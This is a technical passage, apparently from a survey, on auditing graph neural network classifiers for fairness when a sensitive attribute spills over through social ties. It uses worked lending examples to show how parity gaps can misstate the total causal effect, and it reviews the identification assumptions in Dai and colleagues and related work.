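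Some methods use "counterfactual" for an intervention that a platform can carry out. *COPF* compares what happens when a platform does and does not show a user a suggested link, then compares the average benefit between groups. These averages can be estimated because the platform can randomise which links it shows and record the probabilities, whereas a lender cannot randomise an applicant's race.

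### Later methods and spillover

Most later methods for node classification do not model how one person's attribute changes another person's features. In *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024) sort counterfactual methods into three kinds. Some, such as NIFTY, flip attributes; some, such as GEAR, also model how the rest of the graph would respond; and others search the data for a similar real node whose sensitive attribute differs. They object that the first two kinds produce nodes that do not exist. Their example of the third kind is *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (2023), which uses labels and sensitive attributes to find matches.

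Even a real node can be the wrong counterfactual for another node. Suppose income is $30 + 10s_i + u_i$, where $s_i$ is the sensitive attribute and $u_i$ is a background term. A borrower with $s=0$ and $u=10$ earns 40, and would have earned 50 with $s=1$. The closest match with $s=1$ also earns 40, but has $u=0$. Training the classifier to treat these two people alike therefore does not correct for the attribute's effect on income.

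The debiasing method of Wo and colleagues uses such matches to change a node's neighbours during training. It keeps ties between groups and replaces each neighbour from the node's own group with a similar node from the other group. On a social network of 66,569 users, the average number of neighbours from the other group rose from 0.73 to 8.13. With a GCN, the parity gap fell from 3.75 to 0.67 percentage points and accuracy rose from 68.55% to 69.06%. The method changes what the classifier aggregates, but it does not remove any spillover into a node's own features.

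Other methods try to disentangle a representation by separating the parts that carry sensitive information from the parts that are useful for the prediction. *Causality-Inspired Disentanglement for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces CDFG, which gives every node a random sensitive attribute and rebuilds the network by linking each node to those with the most similar features. CDFG trains each dimension of the representation to stay the same across the original and rebuilt networks and to be independent of the other dimensions. A learned mask then keeps half of the dimensions for the prediction.

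CDFG reached parity gaps of about half a percentage point on the German, bail and credit-card graphs. Rebuilding the ties was important. On the credit-card graph, the gap was 3.12 points with random attributes and the original ties, but 0.44 with rebuilt ties. However, the rebuilt network is not a realistic counterfactual. The average credit-card user had about 96 ties in the original graph, but the method worked best there with only three nearest neighbours. The method also leaves a user's other features unchanged, even if the sensitive attribute affected them.

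*Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents FairSNR, which aims to learn representations that contain all the information a prediction needs and nothing more. One component searches for the most challenging changes to the representation, and a discriminator checks for leaked sensitive information. Because these changes are made to the representation, they do not show how changing a neighbour's attribute would affect a node's features.

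| Method | What it changes for comparison | Does it model spillover into a node's features? |
|---|---|---|
| NIFTY | Sensitive attributes in the input | No |
| GEAR | Attributes of the node or its neighbours, then features and ties | Not in its causal diagram, though its decoder might learn some |
| Debiasing method of Wo and colleagues | The node's neighbours | No |
| CDFG | Sensitive attributes and ties | No |
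| FairSNR | The representation | No |

Disentangling can remove spillover indirectly if the discarded part of the representation contains it, but a discriminator trained to predict only a node's own attribute can miss it. Suppose people choose their contacts without regard to group, so that the share $m_i$ is unrelated to the borrower's own $s_i$, and the lender's score is $0.3 + 0.3m_i$. The score then carries no information about the borrower's attribute and the parity gap is zero, but switching all of the contacts from one group to the other still changes the score by 0.3. GEAR's adversary is better suited to this case because it is trained to predict the average attribute of the whole subgraph.

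## Why measures built for independent samples give different answers

The lender that scores borrowers at $0.3 + 0.3m_i$ has no demographic parity gap when people choose their contacts without regard to group, but it would have a gap of 0.3 if everyone knew only members of their own group. Its total effect is 0.3 in both cases, so only the parity gap depends on who knows whom. Researchers still commonly judge node classifiers by parity. *FairProp* (2026), a method for learning fair node representations, adopts it as a popular notion in work on graphs.

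### The parity gap when neighbours matter

Suppose the score is

$$\text{score}_i = c + \alpha s_i + \beta m_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $m_i$ is the share of borrower $i$'s contacts with $s=1$, and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is unrelated to anyone's attribute. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are effects on the score itself, not on income as in some earlier examples. The own effect is $\alpha$, the peer effect of changing all contacts is $\beta$, and the total effect is $\alpha + \beta$. For a yes-or-no decision, the score can stand for the probability of approval.

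The average score is $c + \alpha + \beta E[m_i \mid s_i=1]$ among borrowers with $s=1$ and $c + \beta E[m_i \mid s_i=0]$ among the others. Subtracting gives

$$E[\text{score}_i \mid s_i=1] - E[\text{score}_i \mid s_i=0] = \alpha + \beta r,$$

because the homophily gap $r$ is by definition the difference between the two average shares. In the running example, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.3$:

| Homophily gap $r$ | Own effect | Observed difference | Total effect |
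|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The observed difference equals the own effect if $\beta r = 0$, which means that either contacts have no effect or both groups have the same average mix of contacts. It equals the total effect if $\beta(1-r) = 0$, which means that either contacts have no effect or nobody has contacts in the other group. Under complete separation, all of a borrower's contacts share the borrower's value of $s$, as they would if everyone were assigned that value, so comparing the groups is the same as comparing the two interventions.

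Most networks lie in between. *FairProp* notes that people in real networks often connect preferentially to others of their own race, gender or age. This preference makes $r$ positive. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are also positive, the parity gap overstates the own effect and understates the total effect.

The parity gap is the absolute value of the observed difference, and dropping the sign can mislead. At $r = -2/3$ the difference is −0.1, so the gap is 0.1, which happens to equal the own effect even though the group with $s=1$ now has the lower average score. At $r = -1/3$ the gap is zero.

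Under homophily, if the auditor knows that own and peer effects have the same sign, a small parity gap limits how large the total effect can be, because the gap is at least $r$ times the total effect. With $r = 0.36$, as in the two towns described earlier, a gap of 0.05 means the total effect is at most 0.05 / 0.36 ≈ 0.14.

If the signs can differ, the gap says little about the total effect. Suppose an auditor observes a difference of 0.25 and a homophily gap of 0.5. All of these lenders fit:

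| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Observed difference | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last lender passes the global test but fails parity. The university that compares pupils with their classmates is a similar case. Favoured pupils get 10 extra points, so the relative mark contains the term $10s_i - 10m_i$, where $m_i$ is the share of favoured classmates. The total effect is zero, but the observed difference is $10(1-r)$, which is 10 points if classes are mixed at random and zero if they are fully segregated.

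Common causes add another term to the observed difference. In the two towns, the running example gives an observed difference of 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.208. If coming from the eastern town also adds 20 to income, the difference rises by 0.12 to 0.328. This is closer to the total effect of 0.4, but only by coincidence, because the difference would be 0.088 if coming from the eastern town lowered income by 20 instead.

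The formula also requires scores to be linear in $m_i$, the share of contacts with $s=1$. When they aren't, a single number like $r$ can leave out much of how contacts affect scores. The lender that penalises mixed contacts gives an expected score of $0.6 - 0.8\,m_i(1-m_i)$. Since $m_i$ is 0.8 in the east and 0.2 in the west, $m_i(1-m_i)$ is 0.16 in both towns and everyone's expected score is 0.472. The own effect, the parity gap and the total effect are all zero, but everyone's expected score is 0.128 lower than it would be if all their contacts belonged to one group.

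### A gap of 0.008 and an effect of 0.8

The parity gap can be close to zero even when the total effect is very large. Suppose borrowers come in pairs, and in 99% of pairs the two members belong to opposite groups. The lender approves a borrower with probability 0.1 if neither member of the pair has $s=1$, 0.5 if exactly one does, and 0.9 if both do.

Each member with $s=1$ adds 0.4 to the probability of approval, so $\alpha = \beta = 0.4$. The probability of having a neighbour with $s=1$ is 1% for a borrower with $s=1$ and 99% for a borrower with $s=0$, so $r = 0.01 - 0.99 = -0.98$. The parity gap is then $\alpha + \beta r = 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.98 = 0.008$.

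The approval rates confirm this:

$$P(\text{approved} \mid s=1) = 0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.504$$

$$P(\text{approved} \mid s=0) = 0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.496$$

The total effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, a hundred times the parity gap.

The gap is small because almost every pair contains one person from each group, so almost everyone has a 50% chance of approval. The attribute still matters a great deal, because a borrower with $s=0$ in a mixed pair would have had a 90% chance if they had $s=1$ and the same neighbour.

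A homophily gap near −1 is hard to imagine for race or age, but a network of married couples comes close if the attribute is sex. With $s=1$ for men, the lender would approve women and men in different-sex couples equally often, but it would approve 10% of women married to women and 90% of men married to men. Those same-sex couples are so rare that they barely change the parity gap.

### Correcting for common causes

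An auditor who distrusts the parity gap might turn to a causal formula for independent people. Dai and colleagues use one as a comparison. It gives each person in group $s$ the weight

$$\frac{P(s)}{P(s \mid z)},$$

where $z$ stands for other recorded variables that affect the features. The weights give both groups the same mix of $z$, which removes differences that are due to $z$ and not to the attribute.

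In the running example of the two towns, $z$ is the borrower's town. An eastern borrower with $s=1$ gets the weight 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and a western borrower with $s=1$ gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. For $s=0$, the two weights are swapped. After weighting, half of each group comes from each town, and the groups' average scores become 0.55 and 0.45, a difference of 0.10.

This kind of correction recovered the total effect when borrowers were independent, but now it recovers only the own effect. It moves the estimate from 0.208 to 0.10, further from the total effect of 0.4. The raw comparison included part of the peer effect because the two groups had different contacts. Within each town, borrowers of both groups have the same mix of contacts, so the weighting removed that part.

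*Causal Identification under Interference* gives the general rule that the standard formula for independent people differs from the average own effect by a bias. Each term of that bias is the strength of interference times the difference between the groups in other people's attributes. If the outcome is linear in the share of others with $s=1$, the bias is the slope times the difference in the expected share. For the lender's contacts, the bias is $\beta r$.

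The bias is zero if either factor is zero. If contacts don't matter, the own effect and the total effect are equal, so the formula gives both. If contacts matter but their attributes are unrelated to the borrower's own, the formula gives the own effect and omits the entire peer effect. An auditor who wants the global criterion therefore cannot rely on removing the bias. The formula's result differs from the total effect by $\beta(1-r)$, which is largest for a given positive $\beta$ when people mostly know members of the other group.

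After weighting, the relevant $r$ is the homophily that remains among people with the same recorded variables. If eastern and western borrowers also preferred their own group within each town, with $r = 0.2$, the weighted difference would be 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16, which equals neither of the two causal effects.

The rule also applies when the own effect depends on the contacts, as with the earlier lender whose expected score is $0.3 + 0.1s_i + 0.1m_i + 0.2s_i m_i$. In the two towns, the own effect averages 0.236 among borrowers with $s=1$. If everyone had kept their contacts but had $s=0$ themselves, these borrowers would still have scored 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 higher on average than the other group. The observed difference is the sum, 0.272, while the total effect is again 0.4.

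The size of the bias depends on the setting. *Causal Identification under Interference* simulates a study of temporary-agency jobs in Tuscany, where agency workers and other residents plausibly competed for the same vacancies. The true direct effect of an agency job on the chance of a permanent contract was 0.18. The average bias was zero when people took agency jobs independently of each other, given their recorded characteristics. It was 0.012 when entire ZIP codes took them together and 0.158 under a strong regional shock, which nearly doubled the estimate. Clustered treatment alone therefore did not produce a large bias.

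The original job study had no record of who competed with whom. An auditor of a node classifier has the network and can calculate $r$, so $\beta$ is the main unknown. The paper's approach is to find how much dependence would overturn a conclusion. If the observed difference is 0.25 and the auditor is confident that $\beta$ is at most 0.3, the own effect must be positive if $r$ is below 0.25 / 0.3 ≈ 0.83. The same calculation doesn't show that the total effect is positive, since a negative $\beta$ could cancel the own effect.

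### Interaction bias

Zhang, Mohan and Pearl (2022), in *Causal Inference with Non-IID Data using Linear Graphical Models*, target a different quantity, the effect a treatment would have if every person were isolated from everyone else. Interaction bias is the difference between that effect and the estimate from a method that would be unbiased if people were independent. In the running example, isolating borrowers removes the term $0.3m_i$, so the target is the own effect of 0.1.

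In linear models where people's treatments are independent of each other, the bias of a simple regression comes from two kinds of path. One leads from another person's treatment to a person's outcome, and the other leads from a person's treatment to their own outcome through someone else.

The running example has only paths from contacts to the borrower. Each of a borrower's $d_i$ contacts contributes $\beta/d_i$, so the contributions add up to $\beta$ per borrower, or $n\beta$ for $n$ borrowers. The theorem divides this sum by $n(n-1)$ and, in the signed version in their technical report, subtracts it:

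$$\text{bias} = -\frac{n\beta}{n(n-1)} = -\frac{\beta}{n-1}$$

With four borrowers, the bias is −0.1, which cancels the own effect entirely. With 30,000, it is about −0.00001, which is negligible. The bias is negative because borrowers can't be their own contacts, so a borrower with $s=1$ has slightly fewer possible contacts with $s=1$ than a borrower with $s=0$ does.

This result does not extend to most social networks, because it requires one person's attribute to be unrelated to another's. Under homophily, the bias is about $\beta r$ regardless of the number of borrowers. In the two towns it is 0.108, which is larger than the own effect.

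Paths that lead back to the same person can cause a large bias even if attributes are independent. Zhang and colleagues simulate 500 students whose tutoring improves their understanding and therefore their grades. Each student helps five others on average, and those students can raise the helper's grade through peer review. The isolated effect of tutoring is 2, but simple regression estimates averaged 194.11 over 1,000 repetitions. The simulation is deliberately severe, because each act of help passes on twice the helper's gain in understanding, and gains can multiply along chains of students. It shows that the error has no natural upper limit, but it doesn't show that errors this large are typical.

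Zhang and colleagues remove the bias by running the regression on a subset of people with no problematic paths among them or back to themselves. In the tutoring simulation, subsets averaging 76 students gave a mean estimate of 2.0002. The estimates are less precise because most of the data go unused. The method also estimates the wrong quantity for an auditor of global fairness, because it recovers the effect of tutoring without its effects through classmates.

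The isolated effect can even differ from the own effect. For the lender that scores borrowers on their income minus their contacts' average income, changing one borrower's attribute left that borrower's score unchanged when everyone had three contacts. In isolation, the same change would raise the score by 0.1. In a large network with independent attributes, a simple comparison of the groups gives approximately zero, which has a bias of −0.1 by Zhang and colleagues' definition. But zero is the right answer for a borrower who asks how much their own attribute affected their score on the actual network.

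### The gaps in a trained classifier

Dai and colleagues compared the measures on a graph convolutional network that they trained without any fairness penalty. They used two semi-synthetic graphs, which combine real credit-card records with an artificial spillover of the sensitive attribute, so they could calculate the true total effect by setting everyone's attribute in the known model. The classifier was about 97% accurate on both graphs. The table gives the gaps in its positive predictions, in percentage points, averaged over five runs:

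| Graph | Parity gap | Causal gap assuming independent people | True total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First semi-synthetic graph | 5.8 | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Second semi-synthetic graph | 8.3 | 4.6 | 68.8 |

On the second graph, parity gives a moderate gap of 8 points, although the classifier's positive rate changes by 69 points when everyone's attribute changes. The causal formula for independent people is even further off, with a gap of less than 5 points.

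Multiplying the parity gap by a fixed correction factor would not solve this, because the total effect is 3.4 times the parity gap on the first graph and 8.3 times on the second. From the first graph to the second, the parity gap and the independent-sample gap both grow by a little under half, while the total effect more than triples.

Dai and colleagues conclude that neither simpler measure can serve as a proxy for the total effect. Two graphs are enough to show that a small value on either measure does not guarantee a small total effect, even for an accurate classifier. They also report that large total effects remained when they trained classifiers to reduce the simpler measures instead.

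The two graphs cannot show how large the discrepancy usually is, because the researchers generated the spillover themselves, with different settings for each graph, and other settings would have given other ratios. Both graphs also start from the same credit-card records. The results also do not show that parity always understates the total effect, since the university example has a parity gap but no total effect.

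The columns also differ for reasons other than spillover. In the semi-synthetic data, a person's original features determine the probability that $s=1$ and also enter the classifier's input, so the parity gap includes some correlation that the attribute did not cause. The formula $\alpha + \beta r$ need not hold exactly either, because the table is based on yes-or-no predictions, and a shift in scores can change many of them or none.

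The same kind of classifier gave a similar pattern on two real datasets. For credit-card users, the parity gap was 2.0 points, the independent-sample gap 0.5 and the estimated total effect 7.1. For German bank clients, the figures were 7.7, 7.0 and 60.8. These total effects are weaker evidence, because nobody knows the true values and Dai and colleagues estimated them with their own model. The German estimate also had a standard deviation of 26 points between runs.

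The real datasets link clients with similar records, who may not know each other. If a model attributes the similarity of linked clients to spillover, it could estimate a large total effect when the true effect is small.

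## When the effect can be computed from data on one network

An auditor of real data has one network, in which some people have $s=1$ and others have $s=0$. The total effect compares two unobserved networks. Identification means showing that this effect can be computed from the observed data under stated assumptions.

This is harder in a network because people with different neighbourhoods follow different mechanisms. *Experimenting with Networks* explains that correlation between connected people also reduces the effective number of observations. Researchers can still make progress if influence stays within limited neighbourhoods and the network has enough neighbourhoods that do not overlap. If each of 30,000 borrowers has ten contacts, each neighbourhood contains 11 people, so at most 2,727 neighbourhoods can be free of overlap.

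### Colours for positions in the network

Dai and colleagues handle the differing mechanisms by sorting nodes according to their position, using a procedure that Weisfeiler and Leman published in 1968. *The Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm for Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes it as a well-known heuristic for deciding whether two graphs have the same structure. Every node has a colour, and each round splits the colours further. Two nodes of the same colour get different colours in the next round if their neighbours' colours differ. *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025) gives the formal rule:

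$$c_{t+1}(i) = \text{Hash}\big(c_t(i),\ \{\{c_t(j) : j \in N(i)\}\}\big)$$

The double braces denote a collection in which repeats count, and Hash is any function that gives different outputs for different inputs. Take five people in a line, where A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows E:

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | white | white | white | white | white |
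| 1 | red | blue | blue | blue | red |
| 2 | red | blue | green | blue | red |

In round 1, the people at the ends differ from the rest because they have one contact instead of two. In round 2, C differs from B and D because both of C's contacts are blue. Further rounds don't split any of the groups.

Dai and colleagues give all nodes the same starting colour, so the final colours depend on ties and not on anyone's attributes. Intervening on the attributes therefore leaves the colours unchanged.

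Two nodes have the same final colour exactly when their computation trees match. A computation tree lists a node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, but does not record whether two branches lead to the same person. Everyone in a ring of six people has the same colour as everyone in a triangle, because all of them have two contacts who each have two contacts. Colours are therefore not detailed enough if a borrower's income depends on whether the borrower's contacts know each other.

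### Two conditions and a formula

Write $\mathbf{s}$ for the attributes of a node and its neighbours, $c$ for the node's colour, $x$ for its feature and $u$ for its background term. The first condition of Dai and colleagues, Decomposability, is that the feature arises in two steps:

$$a = g(\mathbf{s}, c), \qquad x = f(a, u)$$

The aggregate $a$ summarises the influence of all the attributes, including the node's own. The functions $g$ and $f$ are the same for every node, so the number of contacts a node has matters only through $c$. Dai and colleagues give the example of a social platform user who takes in information from contacts, then combines it with their own situation to decide whether to subscribe to a supplier.

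The second condition, Graph Independence, requires $u$ to be independent of $c$. A borrower's position in the network must carry no information about the part of income that the attributes do not explain.

The background term must also be unrelated to the attributes. To ensure this, Dai and colleagues separately require the colour to block every backdoor path, meaning every route other than causation by which the attributes and the feature could be correlated. Birthplace creates such a path in the two-towns example, so the auditor would also have to record it and adjust for it.

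The formula for the distribution of $x$ when everyone has the attribute $s$ follows in three steps:

1. Split the nodes by colour. The intervention does not change the ties, so each colour keeps its share $P(c)$.
2. Find the aggregate. For a node of colour $c$ whose whole neighbourhood has the attribute $s$, it is $g(s,c)$. The probability $P(g(s,c)=a)$ is therefore 1 for that value of $a$ and 0 for all others.
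3. Find the distribution of $x$ given the aggregate. Once $a$ is fixed, only $u$ affects $x$, and $u$ is unrelated to colours and attributes. Nodes that happen to have the aggregate $a$ in the real network therefore have the same distribution of $x$ as nodes to which the intervention gives $a$. This distribution is $P(x \mid a)$.

Putting the steps together gives

$$P(x \mid do(s)) = \sum_c \Big[\sum_a P(g(s,c)=a)\, P(x \mid a)\Big]\, P(c).$$

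The observed distribution of $x$ contains the same inner sum, but weights it by how often each combination of attributes and colour occurs. Dai and colleagues therefore use a neural network to learn the inner sum from the observed data, then change the weights.

The formula describes one node's features at a time, which is enough for a classifier that uses only a borrower's own record. But the average output of a nonlinear graph neural network also depends on how the features of connected people vary together, which the formula does not describe.

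### Pairs and groups of four

Suppose half of the borrowers live in pairs and half in groups of four, and everyone knows only the people they live with. There are two colours, one for borrowers with one contact and one for borrowers with three. Let each borrower's feature be 0.1 times the number of people with $s=1$ in their home, including themselves.

If everyone has $s=1$, the feature is 0.2 in pairs and 0.4 in groups of four. Each colour has a share of one half, so the formula gives an average of 0.3. If everyone has $s=0$, all features are zero, so the true gap is 0.3.

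An auditor might instead compare the homes where everyone has $s=1$ with the homes where everyone has $s=0$, without adjusting for colour. Suppose the all-ones homes contain 800 borrowers in groups of four and 200 in pairs. Their average feature is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. The comparison therefore overstates the gap by a fifth, because borrowers in all-ones homes have more contacts than borrowers in general.

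### Hidden causes of both position and income

Graph Independence fails if an unrecorded trait affects both a borrower's position and the borrower's income. Suppose outgoingness is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability in both groups, and borrowers with $s=1$ find homes in larger groups more easily. A borrower joins a group of four if outgoingness plus $s$ is at least 2, and otherwise lives in a pair. Everyone lives with people of their own group, and the groups are of equal size. Income is 30 plus 10 for each point of outgoingness, so nobody's attribute affects it. These are the average incomes:

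| | Pairs | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| $s=0$ | 35 | 50 |
| $s=1$ | 30 | 45 |

Borrowers with $s=1$ earn 5 less in both kinds of home, so adjusting for colour gives an effect of −5, although the true effect is zero. A borrower with $s=1$ doesn't need to be as outgoing to join a group of four, so among people in the same kind of home, those with $s=1$ are less outgoing on average.

The unadjusted comparison happens to be correct here, since both groups earn 40 on average. But the auditor cannot know that, because a different model fits the same data. In that model, outgoingness has no effect on income, living in a group of four raises income by 15 on average, and $s=1$ lowers it by 5. If luck gives incomes the same spread in each cell as before, the two models produce identical data, even though the total effect is zero in the first and −5 in the second. No method can distinguish them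 using these data alone. Dai and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general with the hedge criterion, a graphical test for effects that observational data cannot determine.

The violation is milder if the hidden trait is unrelated to the attributes among people of the same colour. Suppose everyone in a group of four has a feature value 0.1 higher for some unrelated reason. Comparing all-ones and all-zeros homes separately for each colour still gives 0.2 and 0.4, which average to the correct 0.3. But the formula above gives the wrong answer because $P(x \mid a)$ pools the two colours. If half of the borrowers with an aggregate of 0 and half of those with 0.2 live in groups of four, the formula gives (0.25 + 0.5)/2 − 0.05 = 0.325.

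The formula also requires that the attributes do not affect who is connected to whom. Dai and colleagues present this as part of Graph Independence, but it is a separate assumption, because $u$ can be independent of colour even if the attributes affect ties. *Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations* (2026) calls a fixed network a common assumption that can be restrictive. For instance, people may change their contact behaviour when an HIV prevention drug becomes available.

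### How far influence travels

Dai and colleagues state that two nodes have the same aggregate if they have the same colour and the same collection of attributes among themselves and their neighbours. This claim can fail when influence travels two steps. In the line of five people, suppose a direct contact with $s=1$ adds 0.2 to C's aggregate and a contact's contact with $s=1$ adds 0.1. C's aggregate is then 0.2 if only B has $s=1$ but 0.1 if only A does, even though in both cases C is green and the collection contains one 1 and four 0s.

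It can even fail at one step if the collection does not mark which attribute is the node's own. In the running example, a borrower with $s=1$ whose only contact has $s=0$ has an expected score of 0.4, but swapping the two attributes raises it to 0.6.

To fix this, the auditor can record where each attribute occurs in the computation tree. This is unnecessary when comparing everyone having $s=1$ with everyone having $s=0$, because identical attributes can be placed in only one way. The problem arises when a model learns from mixed neighbourhoods, where message passing with enough rounds preserves the placement.

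If people's outcomes influence each other, counting influence only up to a fixed number of steps through the network misses part of the effect. Bhadra and Schweinberger warn that this contagion lets a person's treatment affect anyone else, not just neighbours, and can bias estimates of indirect effects. Suppose a person's outcome rises by 0.05 if they have $s=1$, by 0.15 if all their contacts do, and by half of any rise in their contacts' average outcome. The total effect is then (0.05 + 0.15)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Counting influence up to one step away gives 0.225, and up to five steps gives 0.389.

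Leung and Loupos (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks for Causal Inference Under Network Confounding*, allow for contagion by assuming that influence fades with distance, as it does in this example. They show that a graph neural network can then be adequate with few rounds, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

### Neighbourhoods that hardly occur

Identification also requires overlap, meaning that the data must contain the situations the auditor wants to compare. The formula Bhattacharya and Sen use requires every assignment of treatments to the whole network to have positive probability. With 30,000 borrowers and even odds, the probability that all have $s=1$ is $2^{-30{,}000}$, which is positive but too small to be useful in practice. Limiting influence to neighbourhoods makes the requirement more realistic. Dai and colleagues require that, for every colour,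 some neighbourhoods can be all ones and some all zeros.

Even those neighbourhoods can be very rare. If a borrower has ten contacts and all eleven attributes are independent with even odds, the neighbourhood is all ones with probability 1 in 2,048. In a network of 30,000 such borrowers, about 15 have an all-ones neighbourhood and about 15 an all-zeros one. If there are more than 15 colours, some will lack at least one of the two. Users in the credit-card graph have about 96 ties on average, which under the same assumptions lowers the probability to about 1 in $10^{29}$.

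Homophily makes uniform neighbourhoods more common, but this does not always help the auditor estimate the effect. In the eastern town, where 80% of people have $s=1$, the probability that a borrower and all ten of their contacts have $s=1$ is 8.6%. In the western town, where 20% of people have $s=1$, it is 1 in 49 million. Because birthplace affects income, the auditor must compare borrowers within each town, and the western town has almost no neighbourhoods where everyone has $s=1$.

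Decomposability can reduce the problem by letting the auditor pool borrowers who have different colours but the same aggregate. If the aggregate depends only on the borrower's own attribute and the share of contacts with $s=1$, a borrower with one contact can stand in for a borrower with ten. If each person independently has even odds of $s=1$, a quarter of borrowers with one contact have an all-ones neighbourhood, which includes the borrower. But if the aggregate is a count, the auditor can estimate the effect of eleven ones only from borrowers with at least ten contacts.

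The global criterion requires data at exposures near 0 and 1, which applied researchers often discard. *Big Wins, Small Net Gains* (2025), a study of the first entry of industries in Puerto Rico, drops these observations because few comparable units exist there. This is reasonable for estimating effects at intermediate exposures, but an auditor who did the same would have to extrapolate from mixed neighbourhoods to uniform ones. The audit would then miss a lender's rule that adds 0.4 to the score only when the borrower and all the borrower's contacts have $s=1$.

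Estimating the effect of a person's own attribute requires a different kind of overlap. *Local Interference* (O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee, 2025) requires that for each treated person there are untreated people who experience the same interference. Suppose borrower 2's attribute affects borrowers 1 and 3 equally, borrower 1 has $s=1$ and borrower 3 has $s=0$. If their incomes would otherwise be the same, subtracting borrower 3's income from borrower 1's gives the effect of borrower 1's own attribute. But if borrower 1's attribute also affects borrower 3, the two no longer experience the same interference, and the subtraction no longer gives that effect.

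O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee also prove that, even with this overlap, data cannot determine the effect a treatment would have on an isolated person unless the analyst restricts the form of the model. The total effect is easier in this respect because uniform neighbourhoods can occur in the data.

### Traits that shape friendships

People may also choose their contacts because of traits that nobody recorded. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate this with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. Or the same thrill-seeking that made them both jump may have made them both fond of roller coasters, which is how they became friends. Restraining Joey would tend to keep Ian from jumping only in the first case.

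Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unobserved trait drives both friendships and behaviour, researchers cannot separate influence from similarity in observational data without strong further assumptions. Assuming linear relationships and independent noise is not enough. Recording many traits may not be enough either. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of how an online service spread among users of an instant messaging service, in which the researchers matched people on 46 variables but could still have mistaken an unrecorded similarity for influence.

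Their proof concerns behaviour that spreads between friends, which race does not, but the same kind of hidden trait can mislead an auditor studying the effect of a sensitive attribute. Suppose everyone has one contact, chosen at random from people of the same social status. Having $s=1$ adds one point of status, and so does having a degree. Half the people with each value of $s$ have a degree. A degree raises income by 30, but the lender does not record who has one. Nobody's sensitive attribute affects anyone's income.

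In this network, the all-ones pairs include everyone with $s=1$ and a degree, since people of the highest status only pair with each other. The all-zeros pairs include everyone with $s=0$ and no degree. Two thirds of the people in all-ones pairs therefore have a degree, compared with one third in all-zeros pairs. This makes average income differ by 10 between the two kinds of pair, although the true total effect is zero.

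Everyone in this example has the same colour, so Graph Independence holds. The example violates the requirement that the background term be unrelated to the attributes of the whole neighbourhood. The background term is still unrelated to each person's own attribute, so the simple difference between the two groups' average incomes is correctly zero.

Shalizi and Thomas note that influence becomes identifiable if the analyst records either the part of the trait that affects behaviour or the part that affects friendships. In the example, recording degrees solves the problem. Recording status helps an auditor estimate the peer effect, because the auditor can work out who has a degree from each person's own attribute and status, but it does not help with the total effect. Among people with one point of status, those with $s=1$ have no degree and those with $s=0$ all have one, so comparing them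 gives −30.

*Counterfactual Fairness on Graphs* (Ling and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that identifies hidden confounders. Different models can produce identical data, so any such method must rely on assumptions about how those confounders work.

Dai and colleagues argue that Graph Independence holds for their credit-card and German bank data because they built the ties from a separate set of features. This argument is weak without further evidence, because separate features can still be related. For example, a client with unusual payments has few similar clients, and so perhaps few ties, and may also have an unusual income.

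### Other sets of assumptions

Yang and colleagues, who proposed self-fairness and peer-fairness, assume a known exposure mapping, overlap and no unmeasured confounding. The exposure mapping replaces colours with a rule that the analyst chooses, such as the share of contacts with $s=1$. This makes estimation much easier, since borrowers with very different positions can have the same exposure. The hidden-trait problem remains, because the method only assumes that there is no unmeasured confounding.

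A wrong mapping can cause large errors. Suppose every borrower has four contacts, each of whom independently has $s=1$ with probability 1/2. Suppose also that a borrower's score rises by 0.3 if at least three contacts have $s=1$. An analyst who believes two are enough compares borrowers who have at least two such contacts with the rest. Only 5 in 11 of the borrowers with at least two have three or more, so the estimate is 0.3 × 5/11 ≈ 0.14, less than half of the true effect.

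Schröder, Oprescu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings*, calculate a range of possible effects instead of a single number. The analyst specifies how wrong the exposure mapping might be. For example, if the assumed threshold is two contacts but the true one could be anywhere from one to three, the share of borrowers who are truly exposed is between 5/11 and 15/11 of the assumed share. The method then computes the narrowest bounds on the effect that are consistent with these ratios. It also covers cases where some contacts have more influence than others, or where people further away have influence.

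Unequal weights are a smaller concern for the global criterion, because any weighted average of the contacts' attributes is 1 when all of them have $s=1$ and 0 when none do. Schröder and colleagues also assume that people's treatments are independent of each other given the recorded covariates. This assumption fits race less well, since the covariates would have to explain why friends tend to share a race.

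Leung and Loupos allow people's treatments to be related. For example, when people influence each other's decisions to get vaccinated, vaccinated people tend to have more vaccinated contacts, so a simple comparison can overstate how well the vaccine works. They treat people as comparable only if they have identical positions in the network, including the covariates of everyone around them. These positions contain more information than the colours of Dai and colleagues, which record only ties. Adjusting for them can remove more confounding, but exact matches are even rarer, so Leung and Loupos use a graph neural network to find approximate ones.

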